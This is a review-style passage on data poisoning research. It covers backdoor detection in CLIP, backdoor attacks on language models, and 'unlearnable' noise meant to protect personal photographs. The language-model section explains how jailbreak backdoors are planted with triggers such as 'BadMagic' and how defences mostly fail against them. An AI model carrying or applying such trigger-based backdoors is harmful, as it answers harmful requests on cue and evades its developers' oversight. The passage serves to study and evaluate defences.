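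Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. Similar pictures with the same caption, about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, appeared 798 times and were among the most extreme outliers. The researchers suspected that models had learned an unintended backdoor from them. They searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match other photographs to the cake caption, and found one that worked 92.38% of the time on their own model. A similar search on a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger dataset, found one that worked 98.92% of the time.

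A pattern like this might exist for any caption, so they repeated the search on their own model with a great white shark as the target and reached only 45% and 13% in two attempts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values. Part of a cake picture pasted onto a photograph might look like a cake to any good model. The repeated images are a flaw in the dataset, but it is less certain that they act as a backdoor in the full sense.

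The detector assumes that the attacker poisons a small share of the data and has no control over training. Huang and colleagues tested the detector by giving an attacker that control and adding the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the loss, so that training would make them look less like outliers. Detection improved from 99.86% to 100%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but an attack that makes itself easier to detect is not a demanding test, as the group's earlier detector showed. A real attacker would more likely manipulate the data. Clean-label poisoning already makes detection harder: even with ResNet-50, catching 95% of the poisoned pairs means flagging about 11% of the clean ones.

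Still, the result partly contradicts the University of Melbourne article, in which Bailey saw no easy way to detect a backdoor. People who have the training data and can train on it twice can find many backdoors with textbook tools from data mining, the field Bailey came from. But the article focused especially on models downloaded from the web, whose users usually have no training data to screen.

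### Language models

Language models give an attacker more places to plant a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists these as initial training on large bodies of text, later training on instructions and human feedback, and even the examples in a prompt. *BackdoorLLM*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), is a common set of tests for such attacks, covering eight methods and six types of model in more than 200 experiments. Ma is also an author but Bailey is not, so the research has continued without him. The benchmark won one of three $50,000 first prizes in SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks that drew nearly a hundred entries (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*).

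Most of the attacks poison the data used to fine-tune a finished model. To plant a jailbreak, for example, Li and colleagues trained a model on 400 harmful requests with a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without it, paired with refusals. The triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", or combinations of these. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, an open model from Meta, the attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 90% with the trigger and left it near 10% without. The 7-billion-parameter version also became more willing to answer harmful requests without the trigger, so the attacks were less well hidden.

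Larger models were safer against some attacks but not others. A method that plants the backdoor by editing a few parameters worked almost every time on small, older models but much less well on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The opposite happened with an attack on step-by-step reasoning, in which worked examples in the prompt teach the model to multiply its answer by 2.1. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time and Llama-3-70B did so 84.4% of the time. The bigger model is better at arithmetic, so it carries out the added multiplication more reliably.

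Li and colleagues then tried seven defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used GPT-4 to detect prompts containing a trigger, but GPT-4 performed poorly. The other six change either the model or how it produces text. The table gives the average success rate of five poisoning attacks after each defence, for a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests and for one that makes it answer harmful ones.

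| Defence | Refusal backdoor | Jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Storing parameters less precisely | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Removing less important parameters | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Adjusting the randomness of the output | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes | 0.09% | 42.22% |
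| CROW, which retrains the model to keep its layers consistent | 4.66% | 85.62% |

Li and colleagues' comparison gives the undefended jailbreak rate as 96.14%, but that figure duplicates a result for a different task. The right baseline is 84.24%, from their main jailbreak experiments. Against that baseline, five of the six defences had essentially no effect on jailbreaks, and CleanGen only halved the rate. CROW, which Li helped to develop, nearly eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the jailbreak backdoor.

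Li and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. A refusal backdoor always produces the same sort of sentence, which a defence can learn to suppress, whereas a jailbreak produces a different answer to every request. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* relied on a similar regularity in images, where every poisoned example had the same target label. Defences can lose this regularity when the attacker doesn't need a fixed output.

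These defences assume that the attacker had full control of the fine-tuning and that the defender has only the finished model, in some cases with a few clean examples. Someone who downloads a model from the web is in a similar position, and Bailey's pessimism is much better supported in this setting. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small model released in 2023 and from single exchanges instead of long conversations. However, three of the attack methods also planted jailbreaks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with success rates above 80%.

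The work has since moved towards automation with *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which uses language-model agents to carry out backdoor attacks. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) is a benchmark for beneficial uses of backdoors in language models. Li, Huang and Ma are co-authors of both papers.

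## Unlearnable examples and the protection of personal images

A person can alter a photograph before posting it, but anyone who then copies it can compress it, mix it with millions of other pictures and train any model they like. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, cite a report that one technology company illicitly collected over three billion face images to build a commercial recognition system. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, asked whether altering a photograph before posting it could make it useless for training while leaving it good enough for a profile picture. They assumed that the person has no influence over the training, does not see the rest of the training data and cannot change the photograph later.

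### Noise that lowers the error

Huang and colleagues looked for error-minimizing noise, which lowers a model's loss on an image, whereas adversarial perturbations raise it. Training corrects a model's errors, and with the usual loss function the corrections shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right label. If noise brings the loss close to zero early in training, the model has almost nothing to correct on that image.

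The person posting the photograph does not have the model that someone will later train. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in, called the source model, together with the noise:

minimise over θ the average over all images i of [ minimum over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training has the same form, with a maximum in place of the inner minimum. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the source model and the usual bound of 8 brightness steps. Their procedure alternates between the model and the noise:

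1. Train the source model for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Freeze the model and update the noise on every image. Each of 20 small steps moves each pixel by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, then trims any change larger than ε.
3. Measure the source model's error on the altered images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

The bursts of training have to be short. A source model that trained for longer would presumably lower the loss by learning the pictures themselves, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

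This version makes separate noise for each image. The noise keeps the loss low, so the image has little influence on the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues also made noise that all images of a class share. If every bird image carries the same faint pattern, the model can learn the pattern instead of the bird, much as it learns a backdoor's trigger, and it then fails on clean photographs of birds. Making shared noise takes about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for per-image noise, but shared noise is easier to detect because the same pattern recurs across many images.

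### Results when every image carries noise

Random noise and error-maximizing (adversarial) noise barely affected training when each image had its own noise. When all the images in a class shared the same noise, both kinds stopped the network from learning, but only after about 15 passes through the data. Someone who stopped training before then could keep a more useful model, although its accuracy never exceeded 50% with error-maximizing noise. Error-minimizing noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, whether each image had its own noise or the class shared it.

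Huang and colleagues concluded that error-minimizing noise was the only effective kind when noise is generated separately for each image, but later comparisons contradict this. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, another method from 2021, which uses adversarial examples as training data, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21%, while error-minimizing noise reduced it to 24.17%. The error-maximizing noise that Huang and colleagues tried seems to have been too weak.

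A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labelled 94.77% of clean test images correctly. Training on images with per-image noise reduced this to 19.93%, and shared noise reduced it to 16.42%, where guessing would give 10%. Noise made with the ResNet-18 also reduced accuracy to 18.89% for a larger ResNet and 29.00% for VGG-11, an older design. Shared noise made from ImageNet pictures reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 10%, so a person would not need the future training set to make the noise.

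In all of these experiments, the whole training set carried the noise. That might happen if a hospital or company protected a dataset before releasing it, but one person on the internet controls only a tiny share of what a scraper collects.

### One person's photographs

Huang and colleagues tested partial protection by adding per-image noise to a random share of CIFAR-10. They trained one model on everything and another on the clean images alone:

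| Share of images with noise | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The collapse in accuracy disappears once a fifth of the images are clean. Huang and colleagues respond that the model learns from the clean images and ignores the protected ones, which is what should matter to someone who wants to protect photographs. This is roughly right, but the protected images helped a little in every case. When 80% of the images were protected, adding those 40,000 images raised accuracy by 2.6 points, whereas clean versions would have raised it by more than 10.

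A more relevant test protects one whole class, since a face-recognition system treats each person as a class. When every training picture of a bird carried the same noise, the model misclassified almost all clean birds but remained accurate on the other classes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for error-minimizing noise and a newer method. But the protection depends on adding noise to every image in the class. Someone with years of unprotected photographs online is closer to the mixed rows of the table, where a small share of clean images was enough for the model to learn.

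The face study used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. Huang and colleagues protected all the training pictures of 50 of these people by adding noise made with pictures of 100 other people from a different collection. The trained model correctly identified those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

The noise worked much less well against face verification, in which a system compares features from two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The model still verified the 50 protected people well, though somewhat less accurately than the others, because it had learned how to compare faces from more than 10,000 unprotected people. Protection worked only when all of WebFace carried the noise, which cut the AUC from 0.9975 to 0.5321, barely better than guessing. This seriously limits the protection the method offers individuals,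 because a verification system can recognise people even if it never trained on their photographs.

### Undoing the noise

The 2021 paper reported that adversarial training largely defeats the noise. A model trained this way on the protected CIFAR-10 reached about 85% accuracy. Huang and colleagues attributed the ten-point gap from ordinary training on clean data to the noise, but Zhu and colleagues later tested adversarial training on both clean and protected data. With the same bound of 8 brightness steps, accuracy was 85.10% after training on clean images and 84.57% after training on protected ones. Adversarial training itself therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap, and the noise for about half a point. In the original experiments, tripling the strength of the noise reduced accuracy only to 79%.

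Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, explained the failure. Error-minimizing noise makes the loss low at one point, the altered image. Adversarial training searches the surrounding points for a high loss and trains on that instead, so the model again has something to learn. They proposed noise that keeps the loss low even after such a search:

minimise over θ the average of [ minimum over δᵘ of maximum over δᵃ of ℓ(f(x + δᵘ + δᵃ; θ), y) ], subject to ‖δᵘ‖ ≤ ρᵘ and ‖δᵃ‖ ≤ ρᵃ

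The protective noise δᵘ has a maximum size of ρᵘ, and the change δᵃ made by adversarial training has a maximum size of ρᵃ. If ρᵃ is at least as large as ρᵘ, δᵃ can equal −δᵘ, which cancels the noise and restores the original image. The inner maximum over δᵃ is then at least the loss on the clean image. Robust noise therefore requires ρᵘ to be larger than ρᵃ, but the noise must also be too small for people to notice, and whoever trains the model can increase ρᵃ.

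Other countermeasures remove the noise before training. Strong JPEG compression throws away fine detail in a picture, including much of the noise. A diffusion model can also clean the pictures, as in the 2024 paper that Erfani co-wrote. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes both approaches as able to defeat existing methods of the standard type.

Unlearnable examples are also less effective against pretrained models, which developers often adapt to their own data instead of training from scratch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Priors Backfire*, using models pretrained on ImageNet. Error-minimizing noise held a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the pretrained version reached 61.82%. Accuracy fell as they replaced its pretrained layers with untrained ones. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already has useful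 features for real objects, so the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn.

The recovery varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the pretrained ResNet-18 scored 55.53% with the noise and 55.73% without it, so the noise gave almost no protection. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 37.55% with the noise and 90.96% without it, so the noise still gave much of its protection. This may be because models learn less about digits from ImageNet than about animals and vehicles. A more capable developer might also get different results, since the training recipe was weak. The pretrained model reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than ordinary training from scratch.

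### Stronger noise

Zhu and colleagues tried to explain why such noise works. An earlier explanation was that it gives the model a linear shortcut, a pattern so simple that a weighted sum of pixel values can separate the classes. They found this explanation incomplete, because some effective methods produce noise without that property. They instead examined the mutual information between a network's features for the clean images and its features for the altered ones, which is a measure of how much one set of features reveals about the other.

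All nine existing and new methods in the main comparison reduced mutual information more than random noise did, and larger reductions generally went with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). However, mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Changing it directly gave better evidence. Adding a penalty on mutual information to error-minimizing noise lowered test accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%.

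They also proved that, if the altered features of each class are close to normally distributed, reducing their spread lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. Their method, MI-UE, therefore makes the features within each class more alike. The table compares it with the original noise and with the robust version by Fu and colleagues, using the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where lower accuracy means better protection.

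| Training method | Clean images | Original noise | Robust noise | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.45% | 24.17% | 22.94% | 9.95% |
| Adversarial, bound of 4 steps | 89.77% | 84.29% | 39.45% | 31.79% |
| Adversarial, bound of 8 steps | 85.10% | 84.57% | 85.99% | 70.56% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 83.12% | 82.94% | 82.20% | 81.93% |
| AVA, a diffusion-based method | 89.15% | 86.62% | 86.28% | 86.18% |

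Robust noise remains effective at the smaller bound but fails completely at the larger one, as expected from the cancelling argument. MI-UE is partly effective at both, but compression and AVA remove nearly all of its effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an intrinsic weakness of unlearnable examples.

Li and colleagues had more success against pretrained models with a method called BAIT. It first trains a pretrained model on correctly labelled images that carry their own class's noise. It then adds the noise for one class, such as "ship", to images of another class and adjusts the noise until the model classifies them as ships, overriding the features it already recognises. BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. It also withstood moderate compression, but at the harshest JPEG setting accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to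 the 73.95% for clean images. The main experiments did not include adversarial training or diffusion-based cleaning, so it is too early to call the problem solved.

### Attempts at proof

Testing against known countermeasures cannot rule out a better one, so some researchers have looked for guarantees. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, derived an upper limit on the clean accuracy of certain classifiers, which holds with high probability. They start from the parameters θ̂ of a model that the protector has trained, and cover classifiers with parameters

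θ̂ + v + random Gaussian noise, where ‖v‖ ≤ η

The limit applies however someone arrived at those parameters, so it is more general than a test against one training method. But it does not cover a developer who trains a different network or whose parameters end up far from θ̂. Wang and colleagues place almost all real-world attackers in a broader group that the guarantee does not fully cover.

They also showed that small changes to a model's parameters can undo much of the original noise's effect. They took a model that the noise had reduced to about 10% accuracy and trained it further on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, allowing only tiny changes to its parameters. Accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Because clean images are useful for training anyway, the small size of the changes is more informative than the gain in accuracy.

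Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, used the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − the probability of the most likely label for x ]

Their noise moves images of different classes closer together, which makes the labels harder to tell apart. They proved that their procedure, with small enough steps, never lowers an estimate of the Bayes error. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because it concerns the altered images, while the aim is to make a model fail on clean ones. A high Bayes error on the altered images does not mathematically limit accuracy on clean images.

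Their experiments address the mixed datasets on which the 2021 method failed. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with half the images protected reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% when it trained on the clean half alone. Because the protected images lowered accuracy, a developer who could identify them would do better to discard them, which is all that some people protecting their pictures want. But harming the model also brings the technique closer to sabotage, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, warn that people could use unlearnable data for anti-competitive or malicious purposes.

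### The disadvantage of moving first

Someone who posted a protected photograph in 2021 cannot recall the copies, and anyone who kept one can use every countermeasure published since. They can also try several, test each resulting model on a few clean photographs and keep the best model. Protection should therefore be measured by the accuracy that the most effective countermeasure restores. Among the specialised countermeasures that Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy was 91.42% for the original error-minimizing noise and 86.18% for MI-UE, compared with 94.45% for ordinary training on clean images.

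*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Hanxun Huang, Yige Li and Xingjun Ma, among others, makes the same point about image protection in general. It finds that researchers have tested most protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. It proposes measuring how much extra data, computing power or effort someone needs to recover a usable model. By that standard, noise that eventually fails may still be worthwhile if it makes scraping take far more resources, although JPEG compression takes almost none.

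The survey also covers two methods that make protection easier to apply. Error-minimizing noise depends on the label a person expects a developer to use. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) removes that requirement, which matters because a scraper might sort the same portrait by name, age or hair colour. *T2UE* (2025) generates noise from a text description, so people need not give their private photographs to a protection service. The survey classes both methods as non-adaptive, so neither solves the problem of later countermeasures.
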